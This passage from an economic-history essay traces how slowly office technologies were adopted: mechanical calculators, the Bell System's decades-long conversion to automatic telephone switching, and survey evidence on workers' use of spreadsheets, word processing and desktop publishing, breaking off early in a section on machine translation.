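| 1820, arithmometer patent | 95 | 165 |
| About 1850, sustained production | 65 | 135 |
| 1887, first Comptometer sales | 28 | 98 |
| 1892, launch of the Burroughs | 23 | 93 |
| 1961, electronic desk calculators on sale | – | 24 |
| About 1971, pocket calculators on sale | – | 14 |

A forecast made in Paris in 1821 that most offices would have an arithmometer within 30 years would have been wrong by more than 60 years. The same forecast made in 1887 for the Comptometer in America would have been about right. The pocket calculator's 14 years are short by comparison, but when it appeared, electronic desk calculators had already been on sale for a decade and mechanical ones for over a century.

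### Why the early machines sold slowly

Hirn blamed the price, but the evidence is mixed. The price of a ten-figure arithmometer fell from 250 to 150 francs between 1856 and 1862, yet sales averaged only 60 a year in the late 1860s. A Burroughs cost about as much in 1906 as in 1892, but yearly sales grew 27-fold from 1895 to 1905. The Comptometer was faster and much cheaper, at $125 for one model in 1903, but Burroughs sold about eight machines that year for every Comptometer sold.

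Later, a low price helped. The Victor company began selling adding machines in 1921 and by 1925 had sold 100,000 of a model that cost $100. Sales of the Comptometer, which cost $300 to $400 in 1924, had taken nearly 40 years to reach 126,000. By the 1920s, though, most buyers already knew what an adding machine could do, so sellers of a cheap one had much less to explain than they would have had in 1890.

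Reliability mattered most at the start. Unreliable machines delayed Burroughs by about five years, from the recall to the 1892 launch, and led the Prudential to offer a £300 prize for a better English arithmometer. Britain's General Register Office, which compiled official statistics, also asked the French makers for improvements. The makers replied that demand was too small to justify changes, though poor reliability was itself holding down sales.

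The amount of calculating they had to do explains why organizations such as insurers and the Census Office bought machines first. It may also explain why the Millionaire, a calculator that multiplied directly instead of by repeated addition, sold poorly, since ordinary offices had far more adding to do than multiplying. According to the Early Office Museum, about 4,700 were sold worldwide in 40 years, roughly what Burroughs sold in 1903 alone. But the amount of office work cannot have grown 27-fold in ten years, as Burroughs's sales did, so it doesn't explain that growth.

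As with hybrid corn, some of the early delay probably came from the sellers. Ten years after its founding, the company had just three salesmen in the field, according to *Burroughs Adding Machine Company*, a history of the firm. Many offices with enough adding to justify a machine may never have seen one demonstrated. The company later sold different models for different trades, and had 58 by 1908.

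The pocket calculator removed several obstacles at once. It was cheap, had few moving parts to wear out and needed no special training. The Women's Bureau (1957), part of the US Department of Labor, still listed operating calculating machines among the skilled office jobs open to women. Twenty years later a worker could buy a calculator without asking an employer and use it for a few sums a day. We cannot tell from the German surveys which of these changes mattered most, because all of them had happened by 1979.

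## Telephone switching: one firm's archives

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that connected telephone calls automatically in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network through regional subsidiaries (together called the Bell System), replaced its last hand-operated exchange in 1978. Unlike a pocket calculator, which a worker could start using the day they bought it, automatic switching required a telephone company to change its telephones, numbers, directories, staff and bills, and to teach its customers to dial.

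Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspaper reports and census data to work out why automating telephone switching took nearly 90 years. AT&T is a useful case because several common explanations for slow adoption don't apply to it. The company had plenty of capital, knew about automatic switches early and owned a factory that could make them.

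### The operator's task

Connecting a call was mostly mental work, although the operator also had to plug a cord into a board. When a lamp lit up, she listened to the caller's request, worked out where to find the line among thousands, checked that it was free and rang it. She also monitored the call and wrote a ticket if the company needed one for billing.

In large exchanges, an "A" operator took the request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who completed the connection. At peak times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour, or roughly one every 14 seconds, and a B operator handled 800 to 1,000, or roughly one every 4 seconds. Dealing with the caller evidently took much longer than making the connection.

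Operators also did many things that had little to do with switching. According to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019), they took messages, made wake-up calls, gave out sports scores and summoned doctors.

### What the machine did instead

Strowger's 1891 patent described a system for up to 99 telephones. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, each telephone had two buttons, one for each digit of the number. Every press sent an electric pulse to the exchange, where it moved a mechanical arm towards the right contact.

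Later exchanges used a dial and a chain of switches. *Telephone Service* (1921), a guide from the US Bureau of Standards, explains the system. Suppose a caller wants number 4375. When they lift the receiver, a switch at the exchange connects their line to an idle selector, and a dial tone shows that the equipment is ready. Dialling 4 sends four pulses, which move the selector to the lines in the 4000s. The 3 moves a second selector to the 4300s. The 7 and the 5 move a final switch, the connector, to one of those hundred lines. If that line is free, the connector rings it. When someone answers, the current in the caller's line reverses, which can advance a meter for billing. Hanging up releases all the switches.

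The machine took over only part of the operator's task. It couldn't recognize speech, so callers had to look up the number and enter it themselves. Bell managers disliked this, according to Price, because they wanted telephoning to be as easy as possible for the customer.

In 1921 the system still needed operators for long-distance calls, most rural lines, most public telephones, and shared lines on which the company charged by the call. A city that converted one exchange at a time needed extra equipment to connect calls between dial and manual customers. AT&T's engineers expected the machines to reduce the number of operators by 70 to 80%.

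Strowger's first design also worked only in small communities. According to the Bureau of Standards, automatic switching could not compete with operators on quality of service until a redesign around 1905, 16 years after the invention.

### From 1889 to 1978

The first commercial automatic exchange opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892. Most early buyers were independent telephone companies, thousands of which entered the business after Bell's original patents expired in 1894. By 1915 the independents had about 400,000 automatic lines and the Bell System had none, according to figures from the historian Kenneth Lipartito in a blog post on telephone statistics, *upgrading U.S. telephone network technology* (2010).

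AT&T ran pilot tests of automatic switching equipment in the early 1900s, but according to an internal history, the equipment "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual". Its engineers inspected independent companies' exchanges in 1904 and tested automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907. In 1917 they recommended it for large cities with several exchanges. The first Bell installation opened in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and TelephoneWorld's *Telephone Switch Timeline* notes that Automatic Electric, the independents' supplier, installed it.

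| Year | Share of Bell telephones with dial service |
|---|---|
| 1915 | 0% |
| 1920 | 2% |
| 1930 | 32% |
| 1940 | 60% |
| 1978 | 100% |

Automatic switching reached 60% of Bell telephones in 1940, 51 years after its invention, 48 years after the La Porte exchange, 23 years after AT&T's engineers first judged it good enough for large cities, and 21 years after Norfolk. Across all American companies, the share of telephones with automatic switching did not reach 75% until 1950. The country's last hand-operated switchboard, near Fresno, California, stayed in use until 1991, according to Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*.

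A single logistic curve fits these figures badly. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, growth between 1920 and 1930 implies a takeover time of 14 years, while growth between 1930 and 1940 implies 38 years. The Great Depression held back new installations in the 1930s, and wartime limits on copper almost stopped them in the 1940s. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that both interruptions were too short to explain why the process continued into the 1970s.

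### Dating the change city by city

AT&T had no central list of conversions because its regional companies decided when to convert each exchange. In the archives, Feigenbaum and Gross found a 1937 document that gave the first conversion date for American cities of more than 50,000 people. For smaller places they searched three newspaper databases and reviewed over 26,000 pages. Local papers nearly always reported a conversion, since readers had to know when to start dialling.

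The search found 688 cities that had converted at least one exchange before the April 1940 census. When the newspapers and the AT&T list covered the same city, their dates nearly always matched. Most of the exceptions were exchanges owned by independent companies.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a companion paper about the effect on workers, uses the same dates and finds that 86 of the 100 largest American cities had converted at least one exchange by 1940. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually converted all at once, but larger ones converted exchange by exchange, sometimes over decades, so a city counted among the 86 could still have residents who couldn't dial. Each exchange typically needed two to three years of preparation, although the final switch from operators to machines took a few minutes.

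### A task connected to everything else

Feigenbaum and Gross give two explanations for the delay. One is that AT&T had built its whole business around operators, so it could not replace them without changing much else.

| Part of the business | With operators | With dial service |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | No dial | A dial on every telephone |
| Numbers | An exchange name and four digits, spoken aloud | A code that callers could dial |
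| Billing | Operators timed calls and wrote tickets | New ways to monitor calls |
| Staff | Mostly operators | Fewer operators, more maintenance workers |
| Buildings | Rooms for switchboards | Often an extension or a new building |
| Costs | Mainly wages | More spending on equipment |

A detail as small as telephone numbering could delay mechanical switching. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but a dial with ten holes could not send a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Each exchange also had to distribute new telephones and directories before the changeover and keep temporary operators until that day.

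Feigenbaum and Gross also built a model of this problem. Each activity in the firm, such as billing, has its own task and also depends on one shared task, here call switching. Machines reduce the cost of either task, but costs rise when one is automatic and the other manual. Suppose automating either task saves 5 cents per unit and a mismatch adds 8 cents. Automating switching alone then raises the cost of every activity by 3 cents per unit. Automating everything saves 10 cents per unit, but with ten activities the firm must pay for eleven conversions instead of one. The firm may sensibly wait until the machines improve or its market grows.

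The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that it is true. For evidence, Feigenbaum and Gross used the censuses of 1910 to 1940 to study telephone workers in 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which converted before the 1940 census. They compared the change in each converted city with the change over the same years in unconverted cities, allowing for differences between states and city sizes.

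After conversion, the number of female operators was about 36% lower than it would otherwise have been. (The paper's stated figure is "nearly 50%", but its coefficient of -0.443 is in logarithms.) The number of electrical engineers rose by about 14%, clerks by 11%, managers by 9% and mechanics by 7%, while the number of electricians fell by 10%. The remaining operators were older on average, probably because long-distance calls and enquiries needed more experience.

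These results are good evidence that exchanges reorganised their work when they automated, but weaker evidence that the need to reorganise caused the delay, since any exchange full of new machinery would hire people to maintain it. The archives, which describe years of work on making the machines compatible with the rest of the system, are better evidence for this cause. But they also show that the firm had a simpler reason to wait, because the early machines were no better than operators.

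Interdependence explains the 30 years before Norfolk better than the 59 years after it. By the 1920s AT&T had solved the numbering problem, and it gradually developed a standard procedure for converting an exchange. Preparing for a conversion took two to three years, which cannot explain why some towns waited until the 1960s or 1970s.

### Large exchanges first

The second explanation is that automatic switching saved much more in large cities. An exchange with 200 subscribers has 19,900 possible pairs of callers, while one with 45,000 has just over a billion. As a city's network grew, operators had to learn more exchange names and pass more calls through other operators. A 1930 company memorandum warned that if growth continued, within a few years AT&T would need most of the young women it could recruit.

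The order in which cities converted fits this explanation. The table groups cities by the date of their first automatic exchange and gives their average adult population in 1910.

| First automatic exchange | Cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 29 | 38,900 |
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,800 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,900 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,400 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,100 |
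| None found by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,100 |

By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least one automatic exchange, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of cities ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Among cities that converted between 1920 and 1940, a city with twice the population of another converted about 1.2 years earlier. The threshold model predicts this pattern if the savings depend on city size. But city size and state together account for only about a quarter of the variation in conversion dates.

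The 1917 recommendation that the regional companies start with large cities could also explain part of the pattern. But AT&T's engineers based that advice on estimates of costs and service, so its effect is hard to separate from the economics.

Feigenbaum and Gross model the cost of manual service as rising with the square of the number of subscribers, which is probably too steep. Operators' work depended on the calls people actually made, and most of the billion possible pairs of subscribers never called each other. In the industry figures that the paper reproduces, the number of telephones grew fivefold between 1902 and 1917, yet employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. Better manual switchboards may have hidden a rise in the difficulty of each call, and national figures can't show what happened in the largest cities. Even so, labour costs don't appear to have risen with the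 square of the industry's size. A slower rise, together with the fixed cost of converting an exchange, would be enough to explain why large cities converted first.

Wages may have had more effect on when AT&T started converting than on which cities it converted first. According to Price, rising wages during and after the First World War were probably the main reason AT&T changed its mind. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities where more young women had jobs converted sooner. But a national rise in wages would have affected all cities at once, so a comparison between cities could easily fail to show its effect.

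### Why small companies started earlier

Independent telephone companies in small towns adopted automation first, even if it paid best in large exchanges. This was partly because the early machines worked only on a small scale. Small towns also often had too few calls to pay for an operator at night or at weekends. An automatic exchange could extend service to those hours, a separate benefit from saving labour on a busy switchboard.

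The independents also needed a selling point against Bell. They advertised privacy, lower costs and freedom from operators' mistakes, while Bell advertised the personal attention of its operators. Strowger had offered the system to Bell, which did not reply.

Later figures suggest that the size of the exchange mattered more than the size of the company. In 1936 the average automatic office served about 5,900 telephones, more than twice as many as the average manual office. But in 1939, among companies with over 1,000 telephones and some automatic lines, the larger ones did not have a significantly higher share of automatic lines. Three of the five companies that had automated more than 90% of their telephones served fewer than 10,000.

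### How far one monopoly can stand for an economy

AT&T's share of American telephones rose from 51% in 1907 to 79% in 1932, and in most cities it had no competitor. *Telephomania* (2014) explains that historians disagree about whether AT&T promoted innovation or held it back. A monopoly has less to fear from a rival with lower costs, so it may put off buying new machinery. But it can also spread the cost over more customers. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a study in which cement plants with more competition were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

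Regulation probably did not discourage AT&T from buying machines. Public commissions limited its profit to a set return on its capital, which weakened its incentive to cut costs but gave it a reason to buy equipment. Newspapers of the time reported rate increases that telephone companies justified by citing the expense of the dial system. Getting new rates approved would have somewhat delayed each conversion, but not by decades.

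Automation took about as long abroad. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976. Australia also opened its first in 1912 but kept a manual exchange until 1991. Something specific to AT&T is therefore unlikely to have caused the delay. These cases offer little evidence about the effect of competition, however, because a state monopoly ran the telephones in both countries.

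The independents provide a better test, at least until Bell bought or defeated many of them. They probably had around 4 million telephones in 1915, so their 400,000 automatic lines were roughly a tenth of their service, 23 years after the La Porte exchange opened. Companies that faced competition started much earlier than AT&T but did not automate quickly either. The comparison is imperfect because the independents mostly served small places, where a machine had fewer calls to connect.

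AT&T should count as one case in a base rate, even though it converted thousands of exchanges. Its regional companies made their own decisions, but they relied on the same engineers, and a mistake at headquarters could delay all of them. In an industry with many independent buyers, some would probably have tried automatic switching sooner, as the small telephone companies did.

Switching was also unusually hard to separate from the rest of the business. Feigenbaum and Gross point to similar cases, such as barcode scanners, which required suppliers to label their goods and shops to install new stock systems. They contrast these with hybrid corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else. An adding machine was more like hybrid corn, since a bank could put one on a single desk and leave its other procedures alone. The telephone lags are therefore a better guide to machines that must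 work with many other parts of a firm than to tools that one person can use alone.

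## Spreadsheets, word processing and desktop publishing: surveys of workers

Automating a telephone exchange took years because the company had to change its numbers, bills and buildings along with the switches. An accountant, by contrast, could buy a spreadsheet program and start using it the same week, whatever the rest of the office did. If dependence on other parts of a business was the main cause of delay, office programs should have spread quickly. The US government repeatedly surveyed large samples of workers about their computer use between 1984 and 2003, so we can estimate how many people used each kind of program without relying on sales.

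### What each program did

VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979. Lotus 1-2-3, for the IBM PC, followed in 1983. Before these programs, a spreadsheet was usually a large sheet of ruled paper on which people worked out budgets with a pencil and calculator. The table shows a very small one for a shop that sells one product at $20, spends $8 per unit on materials and pays $500 a month in rent.

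| | January | February | March | Quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 120 | 150 | 370 |
| Revenue | $2,000 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $7,400 |
| Materials | $800 | $960 | $1,200 | $2,960 |
| Rent | $500 | $500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Profit | $700 | $940 | $1,300 | $2,940 |

If materials go up to $9 a unit, eight of the twenty figures change. On paper, a clerk has to work out which figures depend on the price of materials, recalculate them in the right order and rub out the old ones. A pocket calculator speeds up only the multiplication. In a spreadsheet, the user types the price once and enters a formula for each figure that depends on it. Changing the price from $8 to $9 then updates all eight figures, and the quarter's profit falls to $2,570. The user still has to judge whether $9 is a sensible forecast and notice that the shop's owner has forgotten to include wages.

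The saving grows with the size of the budget and the number of times someone changes it. In a twelve-month version, each new price of materials means redoing 26 figures, so comparing five prices means redoing 130, which few people would have bothered to do on paper. The program took over arithmetic that clerks were already doing and also made new arithmetic worth doing, so its effect on jobs is hard to predict.

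Word processing is older than the personal computer. In 1964 IBM began selling a typewriter that recorded text on magnetic tape, and by the late 1970s many large offices had dedicated word processors with screens, from companies such as Wang. Around 1980, programs such as WordStar brought the same functions to small general-purpose computers. All of these products removed the need to retype unchanged text. Before, a typist who inserted a sentence on page 2 of a ten-page contract might have to retype nine pages, which someone then had to proofread again. With stored text, only the new sentence needed typing and checking. Typists also no longer had to decide where to end each line.

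Desktop publishing arrived in 1985, when Aldus released PageMaker for the Apple Macintosh and Apple began selling its LaserWriter printer. Much of the mental work of preparing a page for print was copyfitting, or estimating how much space a text will fill. An article of 6,000 characters takes up 150 lines if 40 characters fit on a line, and 134 lines if smaller type allows 45. A designer worked this out in advance, marked up the manuscript for a typesetter and pasted the typeset columns onto a board, sometimes finding only then that the article was too long. PageMaker showed the finished page on the screen, so the user could just try smaller type. But the program was not much use without a good printer. Compute! (1991), a home-computing magazine, still described the laser printer as the crucial component, and suggested that home businesses liked desktop publishing because it made them look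 bigger.

### Counting users instead of machines

Sales figures for adding machines didn't show how many people used them, and the early figures for computers had the same problem. Kominski (1988) points out in the Census Bureau report *Computer Use in the United States* that some manufacturers published estimates of their output, but nobody knew how many small computers were in offices and how many in homes.

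In October 1984 the Census Bureau therefore added questions about computers to the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 50,000 households that the government uses to measure unemployment. According to Kominski and Newburger's *Access Denied* (1999), the bureau asked again in 1989, 1993 and 1997 and kept the basic questions about ownership and use fairly constant.

The definition of use was broad. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) quotes the instructions to interviewers, which required direct, hands-on use of a computer with a typewriter-like keyboard, whether a PC, a minicomputer (a machine shared by a department) or a mainframe. Clerks who looked up bookings on an airline terminal therefore counted as users, even if they had never used a spreadsheet.

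| Survey | Workers who used a computer on the job |
|---|---|
| October 1984 | 24.6% |
| October 1989 | 37.4% (Krueger) or 36.8% (Census Bureau) |
| October 1993 | 45.8% |
| October 1997 | 49.8% (49.4% in a later table) |
| October 2003 | 56.1% |

Sampling error is small in a survey of this size. Kominski gives a margin of plus or minus 0.3 percentage points for the 1984 figure. Which workers are included matters about as much. Krueger's tabulation for 1989 stops at age 65, while the 36.8% in *Computer Use in the United States* (Newburger 1999) covers all employed adults. The gap between the two figures probably comes from older workers, who used computers less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) gives 53.5% for September 2001, but it includes workers aged 16 and 17 and warns against comparing its results with earlier surveys.

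A larger discrepancy comes from a January 1991 supplement on job tasks, which included a question about how often people used a computer or terminal at work. In *Computers and the Wage Structure*, Handel found that 52.6% of the workers who answered used one at least occasionally, well above the results for both October 1989 and October 1993. But about a fifth of the answers were missing, and Handel suspects that many of those workers were nonusers. If all of them were, the share would be about 42%. A straight line between the 1989 and 1993 surveys gives about 40% for January 1991, so missing answers could explain nearly all of the difference.

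One adult usually answers for everyone in a household, so respondents also had to describe other people's work. They probably know whether their spouse uses a computer at work, but may not know whether it is for spreadsheets or a customer database. The figures for individual programs are therefore less reliable than those in the table.

### The share of workers who used each program

From 1989 the interviewers also asked what people used their computers for. *Percent of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (1996), a table from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), gives the 1993 answers as percentages of computer users. In that year, 45.8% of workers used a computer and 36.1% of those named "analysis/spreadsheets", so about 16.5% of all workers (0.458 × 0.361) used a computer for that purpose. A later edition of the NCES table has the figures for 1997. The next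 table shows the results of this multiplication for all workers and for three occupations.

| Share of workers using a computer for | All workers | Managers | Clerical workers | School teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis or spreadsheets, 1993 | 16.5% | 39.4% | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Analysis or spreadsheets, 1997 | 20.4% | 46.6% | 24.4% | 20.0% |
| Word processing, 1993 | 20.3% | 42.2% | 35.4% | 25.5% |
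| Word processing, 1997 | 28.4% | 57.7% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Desktop publishing or graphics, 1993 | 10.2% | 21.4% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
| Desktop publishing or graphics, 1997 | 13.0% | 25.3% | 13.2% | 25.5% |

At most about one American worker in five used a spreadsheet 18 years after VisiCalc went on sale and 14 years after Lotus 1-2-3 did. Pocket calculators spread considerably further, reaching 36% of West German workers about 14 years after they appeared. The choice of start date matters even more for word processing, which reached 28% of workers about 18 years after the first popular programs for small computers but 33 years after IBM's tape typewriter. Desktop publishing reached 13% of workers after 12 years.

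These figures for spreadsheets and desktop publishing are too high because NCES combined separate questions. Newburger lists the 1997 answers individually. Among computer users, 32.4% named spreadsheets and 26.8% named analysis. The NCES figure is 40.9%, which fits a count of everyone who named at least one of the two. Another 1997 pair shows the same pattern: 15.3% named desktop publishing and newsletters and 20.4% named graphics and design, while the NCES figure is 26.1%. So about 16% of all workers used spreadsheets in 1997, not 20%, and about 8% used desktop publishing, not 13%.

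The U.S. Census Bureau's *Purpose of Computer Use at Work by People 18 Years and Over* (1999) gives such a breakdown for managers and professionals together, but none exists for managers alone. Among computer users in the combined group, 42.8% reported using spreadsheets, compared with 52.4% in the combined NCES column. Reducing the managers' figure in the same proportion gives an estimate of about 38% of managers using spreadsheets in 1997.

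The other changes between 1993 and 1997 also need careful interpretation. The share of computer users who named bookkeeping, invoicing or inventory jumped from 45.0% to 66.4%, which is hard to believe for such old uses. Half of all users said yes to a 1997 survey question about customer records and accounts, and NCES may have included those answers in this column. Word processing was a separate question in 1997 and has its own column in both years, so its rise from 44.4% to 57.0% of users is more credible. The share who named databases hardly changed, so people were not simply more inclined to say yes in 1997.

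By 2001 the interviewers were asking about "spreadsheets or databases" in one question and "word processing or desktop publishing" in another. NCES's *Percentage of workers, 18 years old and over, using computers* (2008) shows that in 2003, 64.4% of workers who used computers were in the first category and 67.8% were in the second, or about 36% and 38% of all workers. Because the 36% includes database users, comparing it with the 20% for spreadsheets in 1997 doesn't show that spreadsheet use almost doubled in six years.

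The separate 1997 answers put limits on how much of the increase is real. If every spreadsheet user also used a database, 17% of workers would have used at least one of them in 1997. If nobody used both, the figure would be 33%. The rise to 36% in 2003 could therefore be between 3 and 19 percentage points. For word processing and desktop publishing, the 1997 limits are closer together, at 28% and 36% of workers. The lower limit is probably closer to the truth, because most people who lay out newsletters also write on a computer. Use of word processing or desktop publishing therefore probably rose by 8 to 10 percentage points by 2003.

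### Offices with a PC and workers who use one

Krueger also reports a survey by the research firm Gartner Group of establishments, meaning single workplaces such as a shop or a branch office. Fewer than 10% of American establishments had a PC in 1984, and over 35% had one in 1989. That share more than tripled in five years, while the share of workers who used any computer grew by only about half.

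This is partly because an establishment counts as an adopter once it has its first PC. As it buys more over the next ten years, the share of workers with a PC rises but the share of establishments stays the same. Surveys of firms therefore usually show earlier and faster adoption than surveys of workers.

But this effect cannot be the main explanation, because Gartner also measured the share of white-collar workers who had a PC, and that grew just as sharply. It rose from 7.3% to 38.3% in establishments with 20 to 49 employees, and from 5.9% to 40.3% in those with 1,000 or more. The bigger difference is that Gartner counted only PCs. According to Krueger's tabulation of the household survey, a third of white-collar workers already used some kind of computer in 1984, when Gartner found PCs for fewer than one in ten. Most of the rest must have used terminals connected to larger machines, unless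 several people shared each PC. Over the next five years PCs replaced terminals and also reached people who had never used a computer, and only these new users added to the household survey's total.

The Gartner figures also allow a rough estimate of early spreadsheet use, because office workers mostly used spreadsheets on PCs. In 1984, between 1.5% and 8.5% of white-collar workers had a PC, depending on the size of the establishment. Probably no more than a few percent of all workers therefore used spreadsheets five years after VisiCalc was released. Word processing could already have been more common, because it was also available on dedicated machines and shared computers.

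Office size had little effect on PC ownership. Among establishments with at least 20 employees, PC ownership per white-collar worker in 1989 ranged only from 31% to 40% and did not rise steadily with size. In the smallest establishments, with fewer than five employees, it was 26%. In telephone switching, by contrast, large cities mostly converted first because they had more to save. A PC usually serves one person, so the workload that matters is that person's, and a small firm's accountant may have as much to recalculate as a large firm's.

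### Why growth slowed after 1993

Computer use at work grew by about 2.4 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1993, according to *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, an NBER summary of research by the economists David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger. Over the next ten years it grew by only about 1 point a year. Kominski and Newburger noticed the slowdown in the 1997 results, when computer use at home was still rising quickly.

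Price does not seem to be the reason. Krueger cites an estimate that the price of new microcomputers, adjusted for quality and inflation, fell by 28% a year between 1982 and 1988, or by about half every two years. Computing kept getting cheaper in the 1990s, even as growth in the number of users slowed.

Computer use among clerical workers had apparently levelled off by 1993 or earlier. According to NCES and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 76.7% of them used a computer in 1993, 77.6% in 1997 and 73.6% in 2001. Managers were also close to their ceiling, with use rising from 72.3% to 77.5% and then 80.4% over the same years. Much of the remaining growth after 1993 had to come from people such as school teachers, whose use rose from 49.1% to 60.3% in four years, and from manual and service jobs, where most workers had no obvious task for a computer. In 1997 only 17% of machine operators and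 labourers used one.

It is harder to tell where use of a particular program levels off. Between 1993 and 1997, the share of clerical workers who used a computer hardly changed, but the share who used one for word processing rose by 8 percentage points, and the share who used one for spreadsheets rose by 3. Many of the new users presumably already had a suitable machine and started using another program on it. Many offices therefore had the hardware before some of their staff used these programs, and a forecaster who had treated computer ownership as a measure of spreadsheet use would have been several years too early.

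Training could explain some of that delay. In the 1991 survey that Handel analysed, 21.4% of workers said their computer skills were not good enough for their current job, while fewer than 3% said the same of their reading, writing or mathematics. If computer skills were scarce and valuable, workers who lacked them should have earned less than other computer users. Handel did not find that they did, although the missing answers make the test weak.

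Krueger, however, found that workers who used a computer in 1984 and 1989 earned about 10 to 15% more than similar workers who did not, and that the difference grew slightly even as the number of users rose by half. Krueger tentatively interprets this as a reward for computer skills. If so, computers made workers considerably more productive, and firms had good reason to buy computers sooner. But DiNardo and Pischke found a similar wage difference for German workers who used pencils, and Handel adds that, by Krueger's estimate, learning to use a computer would be worth about as much as two years of school. More likely, employers gave computers first to people who were already well paid. The threshold model predicts the same order, since an hour saved is worth more when the worker's wage is higher.

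None of these surveys measured how much workers used each program, such as hours of use. The 1991 survey came closest, with answers that ranged from "never" to "every day", but it asked about computers in general. The October surveys were also four to six years apart, so they can't show exactly when a program reached a given share of workers. Spreadsheets, for example, could have passed 10% in the late 1980s or the early 1990s.

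### When the jobs changed

Job counts are another way to date the change, since they depend on what employers needed rather than on what workers remembered about their software. The surveys of computer use can provide rough counts for broad occupational groups if we divide the number of computer users in each group by the share of its workers who used a computer.

| Share of all employed people | 1993 | 1997 | 2001 |
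|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 15.8% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Managers and related occupations | 13.2% | 14.6% | 15.0% |

Bookkeepers and typists belong to the clerical group, and accountants to the managerial group. The two groups moved as one would expect if computers took over routine record-keeping and typing while making financial analysis more useful. But the change was slow: clerical workers' use of computers had levelled off by 1993, and their share of employment was still falling in 2001. Their number stayed at a little over 18 million from 1997 to 2001, and their share fell because employment grew elsewhere.

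Individual occupations within these groups changed more. During the 1980s and 1990s, American employers came to need fewer typists and bookkeeping clerks and more accountants. Spreadsheets recalculated budgets, which replaced a clerk's arithmetic and gave an accountant more to analyse. But bookkeeping also involves recording transactions, sending invoices and tracking stock, and firms had other software for these tasks. In 1993 about half of clerical workers who used computers named bookkeeping, invoicing or inventory as a use, and only 28% named analysis or spreadsheets. Many large companies had also moved their accounts to mainframe computers well before VisiCalc. The decline in bookkeeping jobs therefore indicates when firms automated record-keeping as a whole, and spreadsheets were only one part of that change.

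The case for word processing is stronger. By 1997, 58% of managers used a word processor, compared with 44% of clerical workers. Some of those managers must have been typing letters and reports that they would once have dictated or written by hand. Typists could therefore lose work both because word processors removed retyping and because they made mistakes so easy to correct that people who typed badly could produce their own documents. Dedicated word processors in typing pools could already remove retyping in the 1970s. The second change would have come later, because it probably required managers to have computers on their own desks.

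Studies of whole industries give some support to a link between computers and changes in jobs. According to the NBER summary, industries where computer use grew fastest also tended to shift most towards managers and professionals and away from clerical and service workers. This is a correlation, and industries that were already hiring more professionals may have bought more computers for them. The research described in the summary also found that demand for college-educated workers had been growing faster since 1970, before any of the three programs ran on a PC.

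Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, explain these shifts by the kind of task involved. They argue that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, and make people more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication. By this argument, a computer can take over recalculating a budget but only help a person decide which costs to cut. They found that between 1970 and 1998, industries that computerised more used less labour for rule-based mental tasks.

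Their results also show why job counts can miss much of the change. The model explains about 60% of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated workers over that period. Autor and colleagues attribute almost half of that effect to changes in tasks within occupations that kept the same name. A secretary might have spent the morning retyping drafts in 1977, and arranging travel and updating a database in 1997, but job counts would show one secretary in both years.

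The effect of desktop publishing on typesetters is also hard to isolate, because an earlier technology had already transformed their occupation. For most of the twentieth century, newspaper typesetters used machines that cast each line of text in hot metal. Phototypesetting, which projected letters onto photographic film or paper, replaced these machines mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. *The New York Times* printed its last edition from hot-metal type in July 1978, seven years before PageMaker was released. The new equipment was easier to operate, and newspapers could often set type directly from text that reporters had entered on a computer. Desktop publishing therefore could not have caused any loss of typesetting jobs before 1985, and some of the later losses were probably a delayed effect of phototypesetting.

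The two technologies also removed different steps. Phototypesetting changed how a specialist turned a marked-up manuscript into columns of type, but someone still had to estimate the length of the text, and another person usually pasted the columns onto a page. Desktop publishing combined these steps in one program. It also let people publish things they would never have sent to a typesetter, such as school newsletters.

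The occupation figures in the Census Bureau's 1997 survey add up to about 9.8 million people who used a computer at work for desktop publishing or newsletters. About 63% of them were managers or professionals, and 32% worked in technical, sales or clerical jobs. Only about 3% had production, craft or labouring jobs, the group that includes typesetters. The number of typesetters can therefore show when employers stopped needing specialists, but it is a very poor measure of how quickly desktop publishing spread.

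## Machine translation: trade surveys, a platform experiment and labour data

Translation has been through even more changes of technology than typesetting. Researchers first showed a computer translating sentences in 1954 and have replaced the underlying method several times since. By 2025, European translation agencies were using machine translation in about half of their projects, 71 years after the first demonstration but only nine years after systems based on neural networks reached the public.

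### From six rules to language models

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program in New York that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules, according to Hutchins's *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (2004). The rules determined when the computer would swap two words, choose between meanings, leave a word out or add one. One of them turned "gyeneral mayor" into "major general". A news report quoted by Hutchins (1994) praised the English and listed subjects from chemistry to military affairs. But the team had chosen the sentences to suit the rules. The six rules were enough for about sixty sentences, Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported, and Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, thought scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as a hundred rules.

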